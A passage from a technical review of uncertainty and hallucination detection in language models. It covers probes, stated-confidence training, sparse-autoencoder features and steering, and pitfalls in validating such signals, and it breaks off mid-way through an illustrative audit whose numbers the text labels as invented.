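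The P(IK) signal from Kadavath and colleagues is still the most impressive success, because it worked well on arithmetic after training on trivia alone. Arithmetic may be an easy test, however. If the harder sums contain longer numbers, a model can predict many of its failures from the length of the numbers, without assessing whether it can do a particular sum. The training also adjusted the whole model, so it could change how the model represented its knowledge. Kapoor and colleagues (2024) also trained the whole model and report good results on a couple of datasets they had left out of training.

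The two sides have often tested different distances. These results show how much depends on what changed:

| Change from training to test | Signal | AUROC after the change |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset only | Lookback ratio (Srey and colleagues) | 0.82 |
| Answer format | Lookback ratio (Srey and colleagues) | 0.55 |
| Answer format | Internal variance (Srey and colleagues) | 0.75 |
| Short answers to claims in long texts | Internal variance (Srey and colleagues) | 0.59–0.68 |
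| Trivia to arithmetic | P(IK) (Kadavath and colleagues) | 0.93 |
| Correctness with no source to support from a source | Observer probe (Rathmayr and colleagues) | 0.64–0.72 |
| RAGTruth to SQuAD | Logistic probe (Dubanowska and colleagues) | 0.51 |
| Supplied answers to the model's own | Difference of averages (Lee and colleagues) | 0.48 |

Many of the positive results come from tests that changed only the subject or the dataset. Sceptics have also found good transfer in such tests, Azizian and colleagues among factual datasets and Cohen and colleagues among maths datasets.

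The distance between tasks doesn't fully explain whether a signal transfers. Internal variance kept working after a change of format that ruined the lookback ratio, and P(IK) transferred from trivia to arithmetic while ordinary probes failed to transfer from factual questions to maths. RAGTruth and SQuAD have quite different answers and labels, although they look similar because both involve passages. A team can't judge the distance from a short description of the two tasks, so it needs at least a few labelled answers from the new task.

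### Training a model to state its confidence

A team can also train the model to write a better confidence figure. In *Verbalized Confidence Triggers Self-Verification*, Jang, Choi and colleagues (2025) sampled ten answers to each GSM8K training question and trained the model to follow its answer with the percentage that were right. If seven of the ten were right, the target was 70. The training applied only to the confidence figure, not to the reasoning or the answer.

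They then tested the models on GSM8K, on harder maths (MATH-500) and on multiple-choice science questions (ARC-Challenge):

| Model and test | AUROC before | AUROC after | Calibration error before | Calibration error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama 3.2 3B** | | | | |
| GSM8K | 0.506 | 0.813 | 0.207 | 0.057 |
| MATH-500 | 0.496 | 0.630 | 0.473 | 0.178 |
| ARC-Challenge | 0.539 | 0.726 | 0.225 | 0.065 |
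| **Qwen 2.5 1.5B** | | | | |
| GSM8K | 0.496 | 0.677 | 0.193 | 0.055 |
| MATH-500 | 0.599 | 0.603 | 0.379 | 0.259 |
| ARC-Challenge | 0.541 | 0.616 | 0.166 | 0.111 |

Every figure improved, but calibration transferred more consistently than ranking. On MATH-500, Qwen's calibration error fell by about a third while its AUROC hardly moved. Lowering all of an overconfident model's confidence scores is enough to produce this result.

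A control experiment suggests that much of the calibration gain, even on GSM8K, comes from a general lowering of stated confidence. Jang and colleagues assigned the confidence labels at random, so the labels could teach Llama to state lower confidence but contained no information about which questions it gets wrong. Its calibration error still fell from 0.207 to about 0.11, compared with 0.057 when the labels were correct.

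The signals also didn't transfer better within the same subject. Both models had trained on maths but ranked answers better on science questions than on harder maths. Qwen's calibration error was more than twice as large on MATH-500 as on ARC-Challenge, and a change in base rate can't explain the difference, since its accuracy was 56% on MATH-500 and 57% on ARC-Challenge.

Both of the new tests still require the model to reason its way to an answer. *Confidence is Not Universal* (2026) compared a wider range of tasks and found that they fell into two families, reasoning tasks and tasks in which the model must retrieve or copy information. Within each family, learning to state confidence on one task carried over to others. In the reasoning family, it often improved calibration without reducing accuracy, and sometimes raised accuracy too.

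Training on retrieval and copying failed to carry over to reasoning, and training across the two task families made both calibration and accuracy worse. This failure differs from those of probes because training a model to state its confidence can also change its answers, while a misapplied probe only produces bad scores.

*The Source of Competence Shapes Metacognition in Language Models* offers related evidence from models with similar accuracy. Some had lost part of their memory, some had their reasoning cut short, and others answered from supplied evidence. Their calibration often differed greatly, and differences in base rate can't explain this because their accuracies were similar. Some models remained highly confident after losing much of their ability.

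*Confidence is Not Universal* addresses this by separating uncertainty about the reasoning from uncertainty about where the evidence lies. Suppose a user asks how fast a company's sales grew, and the model has to find two figures in an annual report and compute a percentage. It may be sure of the arithmetic but unsure it used the right table, or the reverse. A single score of 60% could describe either case. With the two separated, ordinary fine-tuning was enough to restore transfer between the families.

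## Studies of the features inside the model

The lookback ratio worked on new datasets but failed on new answer formats, and transfer results can't show why. The model may have separate internal signals for different kinds of uncertainty, or the probe may have learned something incidental to its training data. To find out, researchers look for individual features in a model's activations, work out what each one responds to, and change the features to see whether the answers change.

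### Sparse autoencoders and steering

A single neuron in a language model often responds to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites the model's activations $x$ as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at a time:

$$z=\sigma(W_{\text{enc}}(x-b)+b_{\text{enc}}),\qquad \hat x=W_{\text{dec}}\,z+b.$$

Each entry of $z$ is the strength of one feature, and $\sigma$ sets most entries to zero. Training brings $\hat x$ close to $x$ while penalising active features. One published autoencoder for Llama 3.1 8B turns the 4,096 activations at each layer into 32,768 features. Researchers label a feature by reading the texts that activate it most strongly.

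Each feature also has a direction $d$ in the space of activations. Steering adds a multiple of that direction, so $x$ becomes $x+\alpha d$, and the model continues its computation from the altered activations. Erasing removes the part of $x$ along $d$. If $x$ is $(3,4)$ and $d$ is $(1,0)$, steering with $\alpha=2$ gives $(5,4)$ and erasing gives $(0,4)$. If such an edit changes the model's behaviour more than similar edits along random directions do, the model probably uses that direction. Steering doesn't require an autoencoder, since the difference between the average activations for two groups of questions is also a direction.

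### Known and unknown names

In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) asked Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and unknown if it got every fact wrong. They searched for autoencoder features that separated known from unknown names in all four categories. One feature was active on "Michael Jordan" and "12 Angry Men", and another on "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men".

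The researchers asked the 2-billion-parameter chat model 100 questions about unknown names. Strengthening the unknown-name feature made the model refuse nearly all of them, while removing that feature's direction from the model's weights greatly reduced refusals. Strengthening the known-name feature reduced refusals only slightly, though in one example it made the model invent facts about a player who doesn't exist. These were large edits, about twice the size of the activations, and had weaker effects on Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. Most research of this kind uses open models with at most 12 billion parameters, so it's unclear how much of it applies to the largest models.

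In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) describe a similar mechanism in a commercial model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. They found that a group of "can't answer" features is active by default whenever a user asks something, and that features for known names and known answers suppress it. When asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, the model replied that it had no record of him. When the researchers strengthened the known-answer features, the model named a sport seemingly at random.

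The same mechanism can fail without any editing. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous one that he didn't write. Several known-name features were weakly active, and suppressing them strongly enough made the model refuse. The model apparently recognised the name, which was enough to stop it from refusing even though it couldn't recall a paper.

A signal based on these features could pass a test that mixes famous names with invented ones, then fail when users ask obscure questions about famous people. However, Lindsey and colleagues chose their examples because the method worked on them, and it gave satisfying explanations for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Strengthening the unknown-name features didn't make the model refuse to name Michael Jordan's sport, so the mechanism they describe is incomplete.

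*Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (Brzezinka, 2026) measured how far familiarity and accuracy can diverge. It asked four sizes of Bielik, a Polish language model, to say in one sentence who each of 126 athletes was. A third of the athletes were famous, a third were real but obscure, and a third were invented. Measures of how concentrated the activations were, taken before the model answered, separated famous names from invented ones with an AUROC of at least 0.94 at every size.

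Accuracy depended much more on model size. Under strict grading of five answers per athlete, the four models were right every time about 0, 2, 10 and 19 of the 42 famous athletes. A more lenient grader raised these counts to 6, 16, 24 and 33. A system that released answers about every familiar-looking name could release the smallest model's answers about all 42 famous athletes, even though that model was not consistently right about any of them under strict grading.

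Among famous athletes, the concentration measures were no better than the entropy of the first token at separating right answers from wrong ones. Semantic entropy was better at this, with an AUROC of up to 0.87, but it was worse than the concentration measures at separating famous names from invented ones (0.71 to 0.83). The best signal therefore depended on whether the task was to detect wrong answers or invented names. The accuracy results are much less certain than the familiarity results because they cover only 42 famous athletes.

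The models also made little use of the familiarity signal. Across 2,520 answers about famous, obscure and invented athletes, they refused twice and hedged once.

Ferrando and colleagues found a different feature more directly related to errors. In a Gemma chat model, it separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.732, excluding refusals. It was also active on ordinary text about undisclosed or undetermined facts, such as a fire whose cause was still under investigation.

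The fact requested matters as well as the subject's name. *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations* (2026) compared 15 relations between a subject and a fact about it. Models were more likely to invent a plausible answer when a simple linear function could approximate how they represent the relation. This also held for known subjects when the requested fact was unknown. The study didn't test whether linearity causes models to invent answers.

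### Directions for questions a passage can't answer

Other studies look for a direction that marks a question as unanswerable from the supplied passage, which is close to what Joren and colleagues call insufficient context. In an early example, Slobodkin, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *The Curious Case of Hallucinatory (Un)answerability*, trained linear probes on the activations at the first token of the answer. They compared the probes with the model's own behaviour, counting any attempt to answer as a judgment that the question was answerable. These are F1 scores out of 100 for detecting unanswerable questions with Flan-UL2, a 20-billion-parameter model:

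| Method | SQuAD | Natural Questions | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's replies, ordinary prompt | 46.3 | 13.8 | 6.8 |
| Model's replies, prompt mentions unanswerable questions | 92.3 | 83.9 | 67.3 |
| Probe, ordinary prompt | 90.4 | 87.3 | 78.3 |

With the ordinary prompt, the probe could detect from the activations that the passage lacked an answer, but the model usually gave one. A property that a probe can decode may therefore have little effect on what the model writes. Adding a sentence to the prompt was enough to change the model's behavior.

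To test whether the model used the information, the researchers erased it from the activations at the first answer token, so that no linear probe could recover it. The model's own F1 on SQuAD fell from 50.1 to 31.2, in a setup that differed slightly from the one in the table. This suggests the model used the information to some extent. But exact matches on answerable questions also fell, from 87.1% to 82.0%, so the edit affected more than the model's ability to recognise unanswerable questions.

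In *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions*, Lavi, Milo and Geva (2025) tried a simpler method with Llama 3 8B and Gemma 3 12B. They subtracted the average activations for answerable questions from those for unanswerable ones, at every layer and several token positions. They then added each resulting direction to the activations and kept the one that most increased the chance of the reply "unanswerable". The score for a new question is how far its activations lie along that direction.

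They derived a direction from each of four datasets and tested each direction on all four. On its own dataset, a direction caught an average of 84% of unanswerable questions with Llama and 82% with Gemma, slightly less than an ordinary probe (87% and 86%). On other datasets, this share fell by an average of 7.4% for the directions and 30.2% for the probes. Resetting the threshold with labelled examples from the new dataset brought the directions to within 2.6% of directions derived from that dataset, so most of their loss came from calibration. The probes didn't get new thresholds, so some of their larger loss may also have come from calibration.

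The directions also worked to some extent on questions without a passage. Resetting the thresholds raised their F1 scores from 46–57 to 71–79 on SelfAware, which includes subjective and philosophical questions. On CREPE, whose questions can contain false assumptions, they scored only 59–62 with the new thresholds.

Steering along these directions made the models abstain on 96.8% of unanswerable questions, but also on 95.2% of answerable ones. Steering the opposite way reduced these rates to 19.4% and 2.0%, respectively. The directions clearly affect abstention, but adding the same vector to every question gives the model no new information about which questions to refuse. The selection method also favours directions that produce the word "unanswerable", regardless of what they indicate about the passage. However, the score identified more unanswerable questions than the models' own replies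 did, so it did more than predict whether the model was about to abstain.

Autoencoder features have had mixed success at the same task. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* (2025) picked individual features using SQuAD and tested them on other datasets. Lavi and colleagues describe the results as inconsistent. *Dr. No* (2026) used such features to steer models that process both images and text. The features transferred well to maths problems with missing or contradictory information, but poorly to MuSiQue, where it becomes apparent what is missing only after the model combines several facts.

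### Features tied to uncertainty and to error

In *Are LLM Uncertainty and Correctness Encoded by the Same Features?*, Patel, Chen and colleagues (2026) sorted autoencoder features in Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B using cases where the model was uncertain but right or confident but wrong. They gave the models about 7,000 multiple-choice exam questions and measured the entropy of the probabilities for the four options. They classed the quarter of questions with the lowest entropy as confident and the quarter with the highest as uncertain.

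A feature counted as tied to uncertainty if it was more active on uncertain correct answers than on confident correct ones, and as tied to error if it was more active on confident incorrect answers than on confident correct ones. In Llama, 700 features met only the uncertainty criterion, 255 met only the error criterion, and 102 met both.

Patel and colleagues then suppressed features by setting them to zero. Suppressing one uncertainty feature near Llama's output cut accuracy by 10.2 percentage points, and they call this group of features essential. But suppressing 63 of the 160 they tested together lowered entropy by 0.38 with little change in accuracy. Suppressing error features one at a time usually did nothing, with an average change in accuracy of −0.03 points. This is less surprising given that these features barely predicted errors.

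Features tied to both had the most interesting effects. These are the results for Llama on about 7,000 new questions:

| Features suppressed | Accuracy | Average entropy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.9% | 0.82 |
| Random features | 62.0% | 0.82 |
| 55 tied to both, chosen to lower entropy without lowering accuracy | 63.0% | 0.21 |
| 86 tied to both, chosen only to lower entropy | 51.1% | 0.22 |

The last two edits reduced entropy by nearly the same amount, but the resulting accuracy differed by 12 points, so lower entropy doesn't show that an edit has made a model more reliable.

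Even the better edit probably made the probabilities less trustworthy. The largest probability in a set with entropy $H$ is at least $1-H/(2\log 2)$, so an average entropy of 0.205 means that the model gave its chosen answers an average probability of at least 85%. Only 63% of those answers were right. The 75% fall in entropy, which Patel and colleagues present as a benefit, left the model overconfident by at least 22 points.

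The same group of features also predicted errors. A classifier using three of them had an AUROC of 0.787, and withholding low-scoring answers raised accuracy from 62% to 81% but kept only 53% of the answers. The entropy of the model's output, which doesn't require an autoencoder, did slightly better, with an AUROC of 0.805.

The sorting of features is sensitive to the entropy cutoff. When the researchers split questions at the median entropy instead of using the top and bottom quarters, 90% of Llama's features tied to both uncertainty and error kept their label, but only 7.5% of those tied to error alone did. Most of the other error-only features moved into the group tied to both. The researchers also tested thousands of features without correcting for the number of tests, and they used only multiple-choice questions.

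Nourbakhsh, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence*, checked more carefully for features that merely reflect the format of a multiple-choice test. Working with Gemma 3 1B and 4B, they varied the prompt wording and the order of the options, and discarded features that depended strongly on either, on the letter of the right answer, or on the topic and length of the text. Changing the remaining features affected the models' preferences among the options more than changing random ones did. But the chosen answer rarely changed, and the same change to the features could favour the right answer in one prompt format and a wrong one in another.

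They also applied their filter to features chosen by an adapted version of HalluSAE, an earlier error detector, and 95.5% of them failed. The filter ranks features against one another and always rejects some, so some failures were guaranteed. Still, the detector predicted errors well while relying mostly on features that tracked format or topic.

### Overlapping directions for abstention

If a model had entirely separate directions for ambiguity and missing knowledge, a system could read each one and choose the right response. Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026), in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, looked for such directions in Qwen3 4B, using pairs of questions that differ in only one respect. For ambiguity, for example, they paired a question about when the 2006 film *Casino Royale* came out with the same question without the year. For missing knowledge, they paired a question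 about who wrote *Pride and Prejudice* with the same question about an invented novel. They also built pairs of harmful and harmless requests.

Directions from these matched pairs controlled abstention better than directions from separately collected datasets, which can also differ in style and subject. The ambiguity and missing-knowledge directions had a cosine similarity of 0.163, which is low enough to fit Cohen and colleagues' finding that models have several types of uncertainty, but well above what chance would usually produce.

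Even this small overlap matters when the edit is large. The researchers moved the activations 16 units along the ambiguity direction, which also moved them about 2.6 units along the missing-knowledge direction. Subtracting the ambiguity direction made the model less likely to abstain on questions about invented things. Subtracting the direction for harmful requests had a similar side effect. When asked who plays a nonexistent character in a real film, the model originally expressed uncertainty, but after the edit it named an invented actress.

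*A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) found that refusals for lack of knowledge and refusals for safety share a dominant direction, and that features specific to each type emerge sharply only in the final layers. This overlap may come from the reply rather than the reason for it. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) found a more superficial signal in Qwen3 1.7B, where a probe separated refusals from wrong answers largely by detecting that the model was about to write a stock opening about its knowledge cutoff. A probe like this could predict refusals accurately on one model and fail on another that words its refusals differently. It would also miss the cases that matter most for abstention, where the model lacks the answer but is about to give one anyway.

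## Audits of how signals are validated

Dubanowska and colleagues found that ReDeEP's original test was misleading, since a rule that flags one kind of prompt scored almost as well as ReDeEP. A test can mislead if its labels are wrong or its examples contain clues unrelated to uncertainty.

### Labels that depend on length

Researchers rarely have time to read thousands of answers, so many label them automatically. A common tool is ROUGE-L, which finds the longest sequence of words that an answer and a reference answer share in the same order, even if the words aren't adjacent. It divides the length of this sequence by the length of the answer and, separately, by the length of the reference, then combines the two fractions into an F1 score. An answer counts as correct if its score passes a cutoff, often 0.3 or 0.5.

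Suppose the question is who wrote *Middlemarch* and the reference answer is "George Eliot". The answer "The novel Middlemarch was written by the English author George Eliot" shares two of its 11 words with the reference and scores 0.31. The wrong answer "George Orwell" scores higher, at 0.50, so no cutoff can label both answers correctly.

Many uncertainty signals depend on answer length. One based on the probability of the whole answer, for instance, tends to treat long answers as uncertain. Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, show how this distorts AUROC when the measure of correctness also depends on length.

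A signal might give every short answer high confidence and every long answer low confidence. If a model writes 100 short answers and 100 long ones, and half of each are right, the signal's true AUROC is 0.5. If the labels are accurate except that they mark 40 of the 50 correct long answers as wrong, 60 answers are labelled correct (50 short and 10 long) and 140 are labelled wrong (50 short and 90 long). Of the 8,400 pairs of one answer labelled correct and one labelled wrong, the signal orders 4,500 correctly and ties on 3,400. Its measured AUROC is therefore 0.74, even though it does not distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

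Labelling errors unrelated to the signal do less harm. Let $a$ be the share of answers labelled correct that really are correct, and $b$ the share of those labelled wrong that really are wrong. If the errors are independent of the signal once we know whether an answer is right, the formula that Santilli and colleagues derive simplifies to

$$\text{measured AUROC}=0.5+(a+b-1)(\text{true AUROC}-0.5).$$

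With $a=b=0.9$, a true AUROC of 0.80 is measured as 0.74. Every signal's AUROC shrinks towards 0.5 by the same factor, so a large enough test still ranks the signals correctly. But errors that correlate with the signal can change the ranking.

Santilli and colleagues tested eight uncertainty signals with seven labelling methods and found that how well a signal appears to work can depend on the method. Answer length alone did well under labels based on word overlap or text similarity, but came last when a language model judged the answers. They collected four human ratings for each of 450 answers, and language-model judges agreed with these ratings better than the other methods did. A judge can still share a bias with the signal, for instance if the same model states its confidence and grades the answer. Santilli and colleagues therefore recommend checking any judge against human ratings before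 using it on a new task.

### Old detectors with new labels

Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Progress*, measured how much earlier results depended on ROUGE. They tested six detectors on three sets of factual questions, first with ROUGE-L labels and then with GPT-4o mini as judge. These are some of the AUROCs on Natural Questions:

| Signal | Mistral 7B, ROUGE-L | Mistral 7B, judge | Llama 3.1 8B, ROUGE-L | Llama 3.1 8B, judge |
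|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective rank | 0.925 | 0.678 | 0.825 | 0.632 |
| Eigenscore | 0.873 | 0.669 | 0.816 | 0.686 |
| Perplexity | 0.852 | 0.584 | 0.709 | 0.700 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.836 | 0.729 | 0.778 | 0.742 |

Eigenscore measures how much a model's activations vary across sampled answers, and effective rank measures how many dimensions the activations spread over. On Mistral, effective rank was the best of the six detectors under ROUGE and semantic entropy was fourth, but semantic entropy was the best under the judge.

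The paper's headline figure is a 45.9% drop for perplexity on Mistral, but this divides the loss by the lower score. The drop is 31% of the original AUROC and 76% of the original advantage over chance, and the 76% figure better describes what a user would lose. On TriviaQA with Llama, however, semantic entropy's AUROC rose from 0.769 to 0.832 under the judge.

Length probably explains much of the inflation. Eigenscore's correlation with answer length was 0.83 for Llama and 0.89 for Mistral. The researchers also repeated the sentences in Mistral's answers, which adds no information. With four repetitions, the AUROC on Natural Questions under ROUGE labels rose from 0.852 to 0.964.

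Length can still be a useful sign of error. When the prompt included five example answers, the average length of Mistral's sampled answers had a mean AUROC of 0.713 under the judge's labels, close to the 0.732 for semantic entropy. Wrong answers did tend to be longer. Santilli and colleagues found length much less useful, possibly because they asked for one complete sentence, while Janiak and colleagues asked for concise answers and counted refusals as errors. A refusal is usually longer than a name or date but about as long as a sentence, so length can be informative in one answer format and lose its value in another.

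In *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods*, Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025) recommend tasks that a program can check exactly, such as writing code, because these don't need a judge. For other tasks, they recommend averaging over several judges. They also propose testing whether signals detect unfamiliar inputs. This is useful as a separate test, but the experiments with image classifiers showed that a signal can pass it without detecting errors.

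### Word choice that gives away the label

Even perfect labels can't validate an uncertainty signal if they can be predicted from the questions alone. The unanswerable questions in SelfAware include "Did we invent math or discover it?", while the answerable ones come from factual quiz collections. A classifier can separate the two groups by their vocabulary, without any information about the model answering them. *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* (2025) makes the related criticism that a model can recognise a philosophical question by reading comprehension alone.

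The simplest control is to train a classifier on the words of the question and compare it with the signal. The usual version uses TF-IDF, which counts words and gives more weight to rare ones. Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When Not to Answer*, found that this classifier had an AUROC of 0.94 on both SelfAware and KUQ, another set of unanswerable questions. A probe with an AUROC of 0.95 on either set would therefore be little evidence that it detects more than the question's wording.

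Training on one dataset and testing on another is a stronger control only if the datasets don't share the same flaw. The word counter scored AUROCs of 0.89 to 0.91 when trained on SelfAware and tested on KUQ, or the reverse, because in both datasets the answerable questions come from quizzes and the unanswerable ones were written separately. A team could easily mistake such scores for evidence that a signal generalises.

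Pairing each answerable example with a similar unanswerable one removes the clues that a word counter can use. In SUM, a set of maths problems, each unanswerable problem is a slightly edited version of an answerable one. In the researchers' version of MuSiQue, every question appears twice, once with a passage that contains the needed facts and once with a similar passage that lacks one of them. The word counter's AUROC was 0.24 on SUM and 0.48 on MuSiQue. The SUM score is probably so far below chance (0.5) because the classifier learns one version's label in training and gives the same label to the nearly identical version in the test. Across the maths and passage datasets, probes on the models' activations beat the word counter by 0.44 to 0.72.

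These probes also carried over between datasets of the same kind, with AUROCs of 0.77 to 0.97 between the two maths sets and 0.77 to 0.90 between the two passage sets. Probes trained on SelfAware scored only 0.46 to 0.57 on SUM, which seems to suggest that models represent "nobody knows" separately from "the problem lacks a number".

Kamiński and colleagues then removed the part of the activations that word counts could predict and retrained the probes. On SUM, the SelfAware probes now scored 0.77 to 0.80 for three of the six models, but only 0.53 to 0.63 for the others. For the first three models, surface cues had hidden a signal that could transfer. Probes may rely on such cues even when better information is available, so a high baseline doesn't prove that the activations contain nothing else.

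### How much activations add to the question

The same baseline matters when the label is whether the model answers correctly. If a test mixes easy questions about old events with questions about events after the model's training, a probe can do well by detecting recent dates. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* adds questions about obscure older facts, such as who won Best Actor at the 1968 Oscars, so that the older questions are not all easy. It also compares each probe with the best of four classifiers that are given only features of the question.

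On this test, Qwen3 1.7B's activations improved predictions of correctness by at most 3 percentage points. On the obscure questions alone, the probe did 2.5 points worse than the baseline. On balanced samples of PopQA and TriviaQA, however, Llama 3.2 3B's activations added 21 to 25 points, roughly two to six times as much as Qwen's did there. Llama's probe kept about 81% of its margin when transferred between datasets. The paper offers a possible explanation: a stage in Llama 3's training taught it to refuse questions it had been answering confidently but wrongly.

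A probe can also match a baseline's score while using information the baseline lacks. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026), a baseline that combined token probabilities with features of the question had an AUROC of 0.681, and a probe on activations alone had 0.683. Adding the activations to the baseline raised its AUROC by about 0.05. Comparing only the two separate scores would have missed this improvement.

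Another test makes surface clues misleading. *Structured but Silent* (2026) trained probes on Llama 3.1 8B to predict which capabilities a request calls for. On requests with deceptive wording, a word-count classifier's accuracy fell from 83% to 39%. The probes' accuracy fell from 94% to 60%, so they had relied partly on wording.

### Answers supplied by the test

Answers can contain surface clues too. *PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) tested 22 detectors on six datasets. In four of the datasets, the prompt contained both a correct and a false answer. A measure of text similarity between the two had an AUROC of 0.98 on HaluEval. The measure can't be used as a detector because it requires knowing which answer is the reference, but its high score suggests that differences in phrasing may explain a detector's success.

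The other two datasets contain answers that models wrote freely. On one of these, HaluBench, only two supervised probes were reliably better than chance, with AUROCs of up to 0.91. Detectors trained without labels were close to chance.

On RAGTruth, the other dataset, all 22 detectors scored between 0.43 and 0.57. Hussain and Kantarcioglu call the dataset unsolved for methods that use activations, but they had only 500 responses and used 400 of them for training. Rathmayr and colleagues' probes did much better on the same collection with about 38 times as much training data. The larger training set is a likely reason for the difference, so the near-chance results are weak evidence of what a well-trained probe can do.

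Belikova and Rykov (2026), in *Mycelium*, argue that a detector's score depends on both the detector and the benchmark. They classify benchmarks by how researchers obtained the answers, what kind of failure the labels record, and whether the labels apply to whole answers or parts of them. AUROCs from benchmarks that differ in these ways are not directly comparable.

### Agreement and stable errors

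In the position paper *Uncertainty Quantification in LLMs is Just Unsupervised Clustering*, Chen, Da and colleagues (2026) make the more general criticism that most current methods measure how consistent a model is with itself, which can't reveal an error the model makes every time. Slides for the paper give the example of a model that names Sydney as Australia's capital in every sample, so semantic entropy is zero and the wrong answer passes.

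The argument is straightforward for semantic entropy, which explicitly groups answers by meaning. Another family of methods does much the same thing by connecting similar answers in a graph and using the graph's eigenvalues to estimate the number of distinct meanings.

The case for including P(True) is weaker. Chen, Da and colleagues show that activations for high and low P(True) scores form separate groups, and they infer that the method tests whether an answer lies near the centre of a cluster of confident beliefs. But the model computes P(True) from those activations, so some separation is expected whatever the score measures.

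They also listed the 10% of questions that each method rated most uncertain. The lists for semantic entropy and P(True) shared about 15% of their questions, compared with the 10% expected by chance. The paper presents this as evidence of instability, but it also suggests that the two methods measure different things, which counts against treating all these methods as one.

The paper exempts token probabilities, ensembles of separately trained models, and probes trained on correctness labels. It answers the objection that uncertainty should describe a model's beliefs, whether or not they are true, by pointing out that users need to know whether to trust an answer and that researchers already grade signals by correctness. It recommends exposing confident errors by measuring how many errors a signal catches while falsely flagging fewer than 0.1% of correct answers.

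Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, provide a direct test. They call an error self-consistent if 15 sampled answers all have the same meaning as the model's main answer. These are AUROC ranges across four models and two datasets:

| Signal | Self-consistent errors | Other errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.36–0.54 | 0.82–0.92 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.46–0.63 | 0.65–0.86 |
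| P(True) | 0.53–0.75 | 0.67–0.85 |
| Probe, same dataset | 0.75–0.86 | 0.86–0.96 |
| Probe, other dataset | 0.69–0.79 | 0.86–0.92 |

The semantic entropy result follows almost directly from the definition, since the researchers selected errors on which samples agree. The other rows are more informative. P(True) retained some ability to detect stable errors, and probes retained much more, so the criticism applies mainly to sampling methods. Methods that escape this criticism aren't necessarily better, though, since answer probability was usually worse than P(True) on these errors.

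Replacing agreement with probes creates another problem, because probes often fail on new tasks. A second model may help with both problems. Llama 3.1 70B made the same errors on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen 2.5 14B made stable errors. When Tan and colleagues combined the original probe with one that read the answer through a different model, the AUROC for stable errors on the other dataset rose to between 0.79 and 0.88.

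How much this weakness matters depends on how many errors are stable. On the science questions that Tan and colleagues tested, larger models made far fewer varying errors but about as many stable ones, or slightly more. A signal based on agreement may therefore miss a growing share of errors as models improve.

### Explicit tests of construct validity

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models and found that only 53.4% of the benchmark papers gave evidence of construct validity. Just 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. In one of the review's examples, an exam designed to be taken without a calculator uses numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a model's score on it doesn't predict how the model will handle larger numbers.

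Matta and colleagues separate two requirements for a confidence score. It should stay the same when only the wording changes, and it should track whether answers are right. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, tested both on five Qwen 2.5 models. They asked the models for confidence as a percentage, as one of five labels, and as a choice between answering and passing when a wrong answer loses two points and a right one gains one.

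The requirement set before the test was a rank correlation of at least 0.60 between each pair of formats, but the actual correlations were 0.13, −0.07 and 0.25. The models stated at least 90% confidence in 13,121 of 15,000 responses, yet chose to pass on 26.8% of those same questions. A signal with so little agreement between formats is hard to interpret as a measure of one underlying belief.

After recalibration, stated confidence had the lowest calibration error of the three signals tested on a matched set of 842 questions, because it stayed close to the 28% base rate. Agreement among samples was less well calibrated but about twice as good on a measure of how well scores separate right answers from wrong ones. Agreement can't detect errors that the model repeats across samples, but it was still the most informative of the three signals.

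The third signal was a probe trained to predict whether a model's answers would disagree. Ghosh and colleagues looked for the earliest layer at which it worked. In 9 of 11 tests on factual recall, a word counter did at least as well as the probe at that layer. The probe's best layer beat the word counter in all 11, by 0.04 to 0.13, but part of this margin may come from choosing the best of 21 layers. The correlation between stated confidence and the probe was 0.09 on raw scores and 0.83 after calibration on each model and dataset. The increase mostly reflects differences in difficulty between tests, which is another case of the pooling problem.

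### A worked audit

Suppose a team trains a probe to predict whether a model's answers are right and tests it on 1,000 new answers. Of these, 600 are answers to quiz questions, and the other 400 are attempts to answer unanswerable questions from a philosophy forum, all of which count as wrong. ROUGE-L labels the quiz answers. The probe's AUROC is 0.91, and the team concludes that it detects errors very well. (All the numbers in this audit are invented.)

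The team first relabels the quiz answers by having a language model regrade them, and people check a sample of its decisions. The model marks 400 answers right and 200 wrong. After retraining on similar labels, the probe scores 0.86, so some of the original result came from penalising long answers.

Answer length has an AUROC of 0.66, and a word counter given only the question has 0.84. Compared with these baselines, the probe seems hardly worth using.

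This conclusion is too harsh, because the forum questions dominate the test. All the right answers come from the quiz, so two thirds of the pairs compare a quiz answer with a forum answer. On those pairs, the probe scores 0.94 and the word counter 0.96. On the quiz alone, the probe scores 0.70 and the word counter 0.60. With the quiz's 400 right and 200 wrong answers, chance would rarely move an AUROC by more than 0.05. The probe is mediocre but clearly better than the word counter, and the forum questions had hidden this difference.

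The team then matches right and wrong answers by length and by the form of the question, such as "Who directed…?" The word counter and answer length fall to about 0.50, while the probe scores 0.66. Length and question form can't explain the probe's remaining ability, but how famous the names in the questions are still could.

Semantic entropy has an AUROC of 0.71 on the quiz, so the team considers dropping the probe in its favour. Before deciding, it separates the errors that the model repeats in every sample from those that vary:

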